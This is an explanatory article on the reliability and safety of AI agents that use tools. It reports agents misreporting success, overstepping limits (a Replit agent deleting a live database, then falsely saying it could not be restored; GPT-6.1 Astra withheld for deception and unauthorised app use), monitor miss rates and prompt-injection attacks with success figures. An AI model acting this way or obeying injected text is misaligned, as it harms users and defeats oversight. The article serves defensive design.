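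Agents have nearly solved one of the older tests in the family. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on fixing simulated phone problems, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. An average that high limits how inconsistent the agent can be. If 0.7% of attempts fail, at most 2.8% of sets of four attempts can contain a failure, so pass^4 is at least 97.2%.

Scores have also risen on *MCP-Atlas*, whose tasks typically take three to six calls to real MCP servers. Each task offers 10–25 tools, including some that seem relevant but aren't needed. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3% when the paper came out in February. By late October, Muse Spark 1.1 had reached 88.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 87.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

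Part of that rise comes from changes to the test. In April, Scale, the company that runs the benchmark, upgraded the model that grades the answers, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Opus 4.5 scored 69.8% on the new version. The test is also fairly lenient. An answer passes with 75% of the points, so an agent that got three facts right and one wrong would pass, even though a user might not be satisfied with that answer.

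Results on long programming tasks are much less predictable. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents, including ones using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, five times per task. Out of 699 combinations of model and task, 26 earned full credit on every run and 14 earned nothing on every run. The other 94% fell in between. Some of those may have earned the same partial credit each time, so the figure may overstate how much the agents' results varied. On 80 tasks, no model earned full credit on all five runs.

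### Easy questions

Models can also be inconsistent on easy tasks. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. The best of them on this consistency measure, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the lowest score of any model was 18.6%. The top five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they seem able to answer these questions but don't always do so.

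The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than for ordinary easy questions. The models also had no tools, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A calendar assistant that reads event lists as text avoids most of those perception errors. The results are still relevant to tool use because an agent makes many easy judgements in every run, such as which of two events has Jane as a guest.

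### Why identical requests can go differently

A model can produce different outcomes on the same task even when its deliberate randomness is turned off. Rabanser and colleagues found this when they ran each task five times with the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, at zero wherever the model allowed it.

One cause is rounding. A computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after it can change too.

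Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. The order often doesn't matter, as with listing the events before or after looking up Jane. But if the model emails Jane about the new time and the calendar then rejects it, she has been told about a move that never happened. A changing order also makes an agent's actions harder to review.

Results can also vary with the user's wording. A button sends the same signal whoever presses it, but an agent might get "cancel my subscription" from one customer and "end my plan" from another. Many of the 15 models did noticeably worse on rephrased instructions, although most coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail or changed the format of the tools' results.

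These models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy improved a great deal over that time, but overall reliability, a combined measure of consistency, resistance to such changes and ability to predict failure, improved only slightly. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to do a task. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the leading models of December 2026 may be more reliable.

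### Changes without a change in code

An assistant can start choosing different tools even if the company that makes it hasn't changed its code. Most products send their requests to a model that another company runs. If that provider replaces the model with a newer version under the same name, the new version may respond differently to the same prompts and tool definitions. Blankenstein and colleagues had to rerun tests for their study of tool-selection bias after a silent update of this kind.

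An update can raise a model's average score and still break a task that worked before, and a higher average doesn't help a user whose weekly report has stopped working. Good models can have very different strengths. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the scores of the two leading models differed by at least 40 percentage points on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Those models come from different companies, and two versions of one model are probably more alike.

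Developers can reduce this risk by pinning the model, which means requesting an exact version instead of the newest one. They can then test an update before their users get it. Even with pinning, identical requests can produce different results, and developers eventually have to switch versions because providers retire old ones. An outside service can also change its tools' definitions or results while the model stays the same. Fixed-feature software that relies on other companies' services has a similar weakness, but a renamed field usually causes an error there, while an agent may continue and do something else.

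### Jobs reported as done

An agent's final message can be wrong about what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database may contain no reservation. In the run about Jane, the model could write "I've moved the review and told Jane why" even if its call to `send_message` had failed. The user would probably not learn of the mistake until Jane arrived on Thursday.

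A failure does less harm when the user can see it. In one MCP-Atlas task, a user wanted the abstract of a research paper and some details about their own advertising campaigns. GLM 4.5 found the abstract but failed the task because it looked for the campaigns in the wrong database. It told the user that it couldn't find them, so the user knew which half of the answer was missing.

Ordinary software can also report success too early, as when an app displays "Sent" for an email that later bounces. But its developers decide when that word appears. An agent product can give its developers the same control by having ordinary code write the confirmation from the tools' results. If the calendar assistant displayed "1 event moved, 0 messages sent" under the model's reply, the user could see that it hadn't messaged Jane.

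Asking the agent how confident it is helps only somewhat. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their own confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their overall success rate much better than older models' ratings did. On a set of general-assistant tasks, though, the ratings got no better at separating successes from failures, and with some of the newest models they got worse. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, its ratings are right on average but don't help the user find the failures.

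### How teams test and monitor agents

An agent's final message can be false, so good tests check the state the agent leaves behind. τ-bench compares the database at the end of each conversation with the database that correct handling would have produced. Sierra, which developed the benchmark, says the banking tasks likewise check whether the agent opened a dispute or froze a card, however convincing the conversation sounded.

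The final state isn't enough either. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could process a return without getting the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy, and still pass. A team therefore also needs some checks on the path. For the request about Jane, a test might combine these:

| Check | Mistake it catches |
| --- | --- |
| The review is in a free slot next week | The agent didn't move it, or double-booked the user |
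| Every other event is unchanged | The agent moved or deleted the board meeting |
| Jane has exactly one new message, with the correct new time | She got no message, two messages or the wrong time |
| The calendar change came before the message | The agent announced a move that could still fail |
| The final reply matches the calendar and the sent mail | The agent reported something it didn't do |

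Only the fourth check concerns the path the model takes, since several paths may be valid. A check on the outcome can also be too narrow. In one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected answer. An airline might not want its agent to use such a loophole.

Anthropic suggests starting with 20–50 simple tasks taken from real failures and running each several times. That is enough to notice large problems early on, but far too few to measure rare ones. Once an agent passes a task nearly every time, the task can join a regression suite, a set of tests the team keeps running to detect when something has stopped working. Anthropic says teams with such a suite can also upgrade to new models in days, while others face weeks of testing.

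The tests also need checking. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, the agents' accuracy rose markedly. If a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to contain an error than to be impossible.

After release, monitoring covers requests that the tests missed. Teams can track error rates, response times and token use, read samples of transcripts and compare versions on live traffic. A calendar product could also count how often users undo the agent's changes within a few minutes. None of these measures would catch every false report of success, because a user who believes the report has no reason to undo anything.

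### Time and money

Pressing a button usually gets a response in a fraction of a second and costs the company almost nothing. The run about Jane needs five replies from the model, each based on everything before it. If each reply takes three seconds, the user waits 15 seconds, plus the time the tools take. Checking the result with a second model would add to the wait and the cost.

Prices vary widely between models, and a higher price doesn't guarantee better results. On Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, two agents from early 2025 each completed 22% of the 50 original tasks. Running all the tasks cost $2.00 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, or 18 cents per completed task, and $20.16 with o4-mini on low reasoning effort, or $1.83 per completed task. Both models are old and many of the tasks had errors, so these figures only illustrate how much costs can differ at the same score.

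Completion time also varies. In the banking tests, GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 when it searched the documents with shell commands, but it took about nine times as long and used 1.7 times as many tokens. Shi and colleagues attribute such delays partly to models committing too early to one reading of a vague request, or searching without a clear aim, instead of asking the customer.

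Rabanser and colleagues found that the same model can also use very different amounts of time and tokens on repeated attempts at one task, especially an open-ended one. A company can therefore estimate its average bill more easily than the cost of any one request, and it can't promise users a fixed waiting time. It can limit steps or spending, but some jobs will then stop before they are finished.

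An agent's running costs are easier to justify for rare requests than for common ones. Suppose a new button would cost $20,000 to build and the agent handles the same request for 20 cents. Ignoring upkeep and mistakes, the button becomes cheaper after 100,000 requests. Users of a popular calendar app could ask to "Move this event" that many times in a day, but they might never ask that often to "Move Thursday's meeting with Jane to next week and tell her why."

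## What the model is allowed to do with its tools

An agent that works reliably can still take actions its user never wanted. Having a tool for deleting meetings, and a calendar that accepts the call, doesn't show that the user wanted to delete a meeting.

### Capability, permission and authorisation

Capability means that a tool for the action exists. Permission means that the system allows the call. Authorisation means that the user wanted this particular action.

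In fixed-feature software, one click usually settles whether an action is possible, permitted and wanted. When someone presses "Delete event" in a calendar app, the app offers that action, checks that their account may delete the event, and treats the press as their choice. People do press the wrong button, but the app doesn't have to work out what they wanted. With an agent, the user describes a result and the model picks the actions, so the user hasn't directly chosen most of them.

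The table applies this to the request about Jane.

| Action | Capability | Permission | Authorisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the board meeting to free up the hour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email Jane, when the user's employer blocks emails from assistants | Yes | No | Yes |
| Book a room for the new time | No, there is no tool for it | Doesn't arise | Perhaps |

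Deleting the board meeting is the most dangerous case, because nothing in the product's code would stop it.

Permission can also come from someone other than the user. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that teams share and that work within limits their organisation sets. An employer may let such an agent email customers, but an employee who asks it to summarise complaints hasn't asked it to reply to any.

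Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The role would have provided the billing access, but also far more access than anyone had requested. An automatic check blocked the action.

### Is a request already approval?

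Shipper's guide to agent-native apps advises that an explicit request such as "send that email" is already approval, so the agent should just do it. This works well for that example, because the request names the action and the user has presumably seen the email. The request about Jane names a result and leaves the actions to the model. To cover it, the argument would have to go like this:

1. The user asked for an outcome.
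2. Asking for an outcome authorises the actions it requires.
3. This action is required.
4. So the user has authorised this action.

The first premise is true here, but the second is too strong. Someone who asks a colleague to fetch a folder from a locked office hasn't agreed to let them break down the door, even if there is no other way in. They would expect the colleague to come back and say the office is locked. The third premise is often false, because there are usually several ways to reach an outcome.

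The second premise is easier to accept in a weaker form, in which a request authorises ordinary steps that the user would expect and wouldn't object to. People give human assistants this discretion all the time, and without it the model couldn't pick Tuesday. But the argument then can't settle a hard case by itself, because the model has to judge what this particular user would object to.

| Action | Does the request require it? | Did the user authorise it? |
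| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the old event | No, `update_event` can move it | No |
| Email the review's other guests | They do need the new time | Probably the new time, but not the reason, which the user asked to give only to Jane |
| Quote a private note as the reason | No, a general reason is enough | No |

In a calendar that can't move events, deleting the old event would be an ordinary step in rescheduling, as long as the assistant created the new event first. Even then, the deletion might send every guest a cancellation and lose any files attached to the event.

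The private note is the hardest of these for a model to get right. Suppose the board meeting's calendar entry includes the note "Decide whether to close Jane's project". The user authorised the assistant to tell Jane why the review was moving, but not to share everything it could find. The model may still treat the note as useful detail, though "I have a clash on Thursday" would be enough. In the original run, the assistant told Jane about the board meeting itself, which is harmless in most offices but not if the meeting is confidential.

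Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a much stricter rule for its programming agent. The automatic check asks whether the user authorised an action, and it isn't enough for the action to be related to the user's goal. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Two examples adapted from the company's incident log show why:

- A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch of them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.
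- A user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else.

In both cases, the user had asked for an outcome of that kind. But applying the rule to everything would make an agent useless, because it would have to ask the user about the choice of Tuesday at 2 p.m. and the wording of the email. Anthropic avoids this by exempting actions that are harmless or easy to review, such as reading files and editing them inside the project.

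### Which actions need approval

Shipper's guide has a table for deciding when an agent should ask before acting.

| Stakes | Undoing it | What the agent does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Easy | Acts without asking | Organising files |
| Low | Hard | Asks for a quick confirmation | Publishing to a feed |
| High | Easy | Suggests the change, then applies it | Changing code |
| High | Hard | Waits for explicit approval | Sending emails |

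This is one of the suggestions the guide marks as unvalidated, and it covers only actions the user didn't ask for. The user asked the assistant to tell Jane why, so the assistant could send the email without approval, even though the model wrote every word. It makes more sense to apply the table to whatever the model decided for itself, including the details of a job the user requested.

The stakes of a tool call depend on its inputs as well as the tool. The same email tool could send a note to Jane or an announcement to 4,000 customers. If a product sets its approval rules by tool name, it has to ask for approval for both emails or neither. Ordinary code can distinguish between them by checking the inputs, such as how many people will get the email and whether any of them work outside the company.

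A user who has to approve an action needs to see what it will do. "Allow `update_event`?" is a poor question because the answer depends on the event and the new time. A preview could instead show "Move 'Project review' from Thursday 2 p.m. to Tuesday 2 p.m." above the full text of the email to Jane.

### Other limits and their weaknesses

Approval is one of several controls, and each has gaps that another may cover.

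| Control | In the calendar assistant | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow credentials | Its login works for the calendar but not for files | A login that can move Jane's meeting can usually move every other meeting too |
| Read-only by default | It can look at events but needs approval to change them | It can still read private notes and repeat them in its reply |
| Preview | It shows the new time and the email before acting | The user has to read it, and it may leave out side effects such as automatic notices to guests |
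| Undo | One press puts the review back on Thursday | Jane has already read the email |
| Spending limit | It can pay up to £50 for a room | It could book ten wrong rooms at £45 each unless there is also a limit on the total |
| Sandbox | It works on a copy of the calendar | The meeting doesn't move until something changes the real one |
| Warning labels on tools | It asks before using a tool labelled as destructive | The company offering the tool writes the label |

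Undo also works only if the user notices the mistake. Shipper's guide recommends that any change an agent makes appear in the app immediately. Products can make some actions easier to reverse, as Sparkle did by moving files to the Trash. For email, a product can hold each message for a minute before sending it.

Sandboxes are most useful for agents that write and run code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) describes one for Claude Code that restricts both the folders the agent can change and the servers it can contact. Both restrictions are needed, because an agent that could contact any server could send out the user's private keys, and one that could change any file could alter the system and escape the network limit.

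The version of Claude Code that runs on the web also keeps the user's real login out of the sandbox, so a mistaken or hijacked agent cannot steal it. The agent gets a limited credential instead. A separate program checks each upload, for example to confirm that it is going only to the agreed branch, and then adds the real login.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours fixed limits on files, networks and running programs over relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. But some failures occurred through network routes that these limits allowed, and Anthropic had to revise its designs. A rule that allows uploads to an approved website doesn't by itself stop an agent from uploading the wrong file there.

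MCP lets a service label its tools, for example as read-only (`readOnlyHint`) or as able to destroy data (`destructiveHint`). A product can use these labels to decide when to ask for approval, but the protocol can't check that they are true. Its specification warns developers to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A cautious product would therefore ask before using any tool labelled destructive, but wouldn't skip approval just because an unknown service had labelled its tool read-only.

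### When people stop reading the prompts

People get tired of approving every action an agent takes. In October 2025, Claude Code asked before changing files or running most commands. Anthropic warned that this could lead to "approval fatigue", where users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The sandbox was partly a remedy, since it lets an agent work within fixed limits without asking. In Anthropic's internal testing, it cut the number of prompts by 84%, according to Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing*.

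Users approved 93% of permission prompts in one later Anthropic report and 97% in another, from August 2026. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. But 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

In an experiment for Anthropic, a research vendor tested whether people notice a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

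Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results.

| | The check blocked the command | The check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had also reviewed everything the check allowed, they would have caught only six more dangerous commands. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the check still let 11% through.

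The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The experiment may underestimate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose.

Evidence from real use also favors the automatic check, but it is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

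### Letting another model decide

The automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps. The published tests cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check would judge an email to Jane.

The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action. If the second model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

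Any such check has to balance missing dangerous actions against interrupting safe ones. Anthropic tested its check on 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than it should have, and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

| Version of the check | Dangerous actions it missed | Ordinary calls it wrongly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick yes-or-no filter | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| The same filter, with a slower second look at what it flags | 17% | 0.4% |

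Anthropic chose the second version. It would wrongly block about four out of 1,000 ordinary calls instead of 85, but it misses more dangerous calls. The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only 52 cases.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check took this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test built around deliberately ambiguous requests, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic's, particularly because the check didn't cover file edits.

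Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. They may do this better when they review a whole plan. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users who rejected a plan probably wanted a different approach and weren't trying to prevent harm, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans. For the request about Jane, a single preview showing the new time and the email would probably get more attention than a separate prompt for each of the four tool calls.

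### Replit, ChatGPT Work and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. By his account, he had told it to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him, incorrectly, that he couldn't restore the data.

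Lemkin had explicitly refused authorisation, but only in text that the model read, so the system still let the call through. A credential that worked only on a test copy of the database would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. An approval prompt might also have helped, but less reliably, because people often approve dangerous commands. Being able to restore the data limited the damage.

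An agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work can cause harm without deleting anything, and this risk is harder to control. Revell (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies* that the product can connect to Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and SharePoint. McNeal mentions using it to turn customer research into a marketing brief. Suppose the agent finds a private message in which a colleague complains about a customer, and quotes it in the brief. The user is allowed to read the message and to create documents, so every call is permitted. The harm comes from combining the two permissions, which exposes the private message to anyone who opens the brief.

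If an agent put a private message in a brief, undo would be too late once other people had read it, and a rule about destructive tools would not apply. The user could prevent the leak by limiting the agent to a folder of research files. A preview that marked each passage with its source would also help, because the label "from a private message" is easy to notice. The product could also check that everyone who can open the brief can open its sources. That would catch the private message but also block many harmless summaries.

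Sometimes the risk comes from the model itself. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that it also failed to tell people about some of its actions. According to the headline of Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, it also used apps without permission. Ray, Kobie and Gangwar do not say how often this happened.

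Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. For example, if a calendar rejects a booking for Tuesday at 2 p.m., an assistant that tries 3 p.m. is being usefully persistent, but one that deletes the conflicting event goes too far.

The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on this measure. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without the released product's safeguards, while Astra never did, according to Fast Company Middle East. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also found that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. The next version's problems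 show that a new release doesn't necessarily stay within scope better than the last, so product teams need to test this again whenever they change models.

Holding back the model was the most effective control here. A product that had to use such a model would need fixed limits on its tools and a log written by ordinary code, because the model's own account of its actions wouldn't be reliable. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever it uses tools. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the monitoring system can pause or stop an agent that seems to be acting outside the user's instructions, but it sometimes interrupts legitimate work.

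### Who answers for a wrong action

Companies can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. The chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a passenger about discounted fares, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That chatbot only gave information, but the tribunal's reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent that a company has given tools.

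California has since written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't divide responsibility among the model's developer, the company that built the product and the person using it. Defendants can still dispute who caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else was partly at fault.

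If a user approves a tool call that causes harm, the company could argue that the user shares the blame. That argument would be stronger if the approval prompt had read "Delete the live database" than if it had shown a line of code after 50 routine approval requests. To settle the dispute, both sides would need a record of the user's request, the exact text of the approval prompt and the call that ran.

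## When outside text influences the choice of tools

An agent can also act against its user's wishes by following someone else's instructions. Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or tool that the model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. An agent that reads the email while summarizing the user's inbox may follow them. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

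The calendar assistant has the same weakness. Suppose a stranger sends the user an invitation for Thursday, and the calendar adds it automatically. The invitation's notes contain an instruction to email the user's appointments to an outside address. When the user asks to move Thursday's meeting with Jane, `list_events` returns the invitation along with the day's other events, so the instruction enters the model's context window. A calendar app with buttons would only display the notes, but the model may follow the instruction and call `send_message`. The product's code would then send the email, because the call has the right form and the assistant has permission to send messages.

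### Why models confuse data with instructions

Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a name, and badly written code runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the typed text to the database separately.

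A language model receives the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results as one sequence of tokens. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, calls this sequence undifferentiated because nothing inside it sets the developer's standing instructions apart from the rest. Products put markers around each part, and companies train their models to give priority to the developer and the user. The markers make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instruction, but they don't rule it out because they are tokens too.

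The model can't ignore every instruction it finds in a tool result. Good error messages include instructions on which tool to try next, and a user may ask the model to do whatever Jane requests in her latest email. Whether the model should follow a piece of text depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the model has to infer both.

A model can make mistakes without any attacker involved, such as moving the wrong meeting because two have similar names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complicated permissions. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4% of them, or 3.0% when it had a policy on when to ask for confirmation. Perfect resistance to injection would not prevent such errors. A failure rate also means something different for attacks, because mistakes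 happen more or less by chance, while an attacker can search for the one wording that works and aim it at the most damaging action.

Praise in a tool's listing can influence which tool the model picks for a task the user wants done, while a prompt injection usually adds a task that nobody requested. An instruction in a tool's description to call it whenever possible falls in between. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. He warns that developers who confuse the two may dismiss injection as a problem of embarrassing answers, when it can expose their users' data.

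### Tools that are risky in combination

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data even if each of its tools is acceptable alone.

| Tools available | Private data | Strangers' text | A way out | What an injection could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `send_message` only | No | No | Yes | Nothing, because no outside text reaches the model |
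| A reader for public web pages | No | Yes | Yes, through the addresses it requests | Make the answer false |
| `list_events` only | Yes | Yes | No | Make the summary of the week false |
| `list_events` and `send_message` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Email the user's appointments to a stranger |

The original assistant, with only five tools, already has the full combination. More tools create more routes for a leak. If three of a user's connected services hold private data, four can contain strangers' text and five can send something out, there are up to 60 routes (3 × 4 × 5). Someone who reviewed each service separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. Some ways out are also easy to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image or by giving the user a link to click.

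A single connector can have all three abilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes. Willison lists more than a dozen products with similar weaknesses and says their makers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But when users combine tools from different companies, no single company controls the combination.

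Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- processing untrustworthy inputs
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing things or communicating externally

Meta's third ability is broader than Willison's. Removing `send_message` from the calendar assistant would stop the stranger from stealing the appointments this way, but the invitation could still lead the model to delete the board meeting. Meta's rule also covers that deletion. The table applies the rule's three options to the assistant.

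| What the assistant gives up | How that would work | What the user loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text from strangers | It reads only events created by people the user trusts | Help with an invitation from a new client |
| Private data | It works in an empty test calendar | Any help with real meetings |
| Acting without supervision | It prepares the move and the email, and the user approves them | Time spent checking every change |

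Ordinary code can enforce these limits however persuasive the injected text is, but they can fail when untrusted text comes through a trusted source. A trusted colleague might paste a stranger's text into a calendar event, or an attacker might take over the colleague's account. Asking for approval protects only users who read what they approve.

An agent's abilities can also change partway through a session. In an example similar to one Meta gives, the agent could search the web for a venue without access to the calendar, then lose its web and email tools for the rest of the session before it opens the calendar. It could then find a time that suits the venue, but it couldn't email Jane about it without starting a new session or asking the user. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

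### What training and filters achieve

Training and filters are meant to stop attacks without taking tools away. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that keeps generating new prompt injections, and tries to preserve the models' ability to complete legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The automated attacker also generated these tests, so the results may overstate resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

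Anthropic adds a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. In auto mode, a second check can also block the resulting tool call, so an attack has to get past both. Filters reduce flexibility only slightly, but they can block harmless text. For example, a strict filter would stop the assistant from summarising a computer security newsletter that quotes an injection to illustrate one.

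Neither defence guarantees that a given attack will fail. Willison argues that a filter that stops 95% of attacks is inadequate for security because attackers can keep trying. Even an email attack with a 0.1% chance of working would succeed about 1,000 times if it reached a million assistants.

Public competitions give some idea of how often attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply, so a user who read only the reply would not have noticed. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against every model.

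Gray Swan, the security company that runs these competitions, also builds a benchmark from the attacks that worked against several models. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use, where the agent operates a computer through its screen as a person would. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
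| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI published these figures separately, from slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks and with different safeguards, so small gaps between companies mean little. The drop in the rate from Sol to Astra is more informative because OpenAI reports both on the same benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, the setting closest to the calendar assistant.

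Those attacks were fixed in advance, and results look very different when the attacker can adapt. Anthropic also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which trained on 40 coding scenarios and then made 200 attempts at attacking each one. The models in the table had reasoning switched on.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no injection filter | With the filter | Scenarios with at least one success, with the filter |
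| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The filter stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would have worked on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in almost every scenario. Anthropic considers this a stress test because real attackers rarely know the exact setup, and they risk detection with each attempt. The high success rates are therefore a poor estimate of everyday risk, but they show that a low success rate for known attacks doesn't guarantee protection against new ones.

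Fable 5.1's result also depends on another safeguard. When a separate filter flags a request as possibly involving cyberattacks, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of requests in the test went to the older model. All the successful attacks were among these, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter had made the product more vulnerable to the attacks being tested, which a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed.

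Resistance to attacks during computer use has improved quickly. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards in February 2026 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In September, an adaptive attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1, though the two tests may not have been identical.

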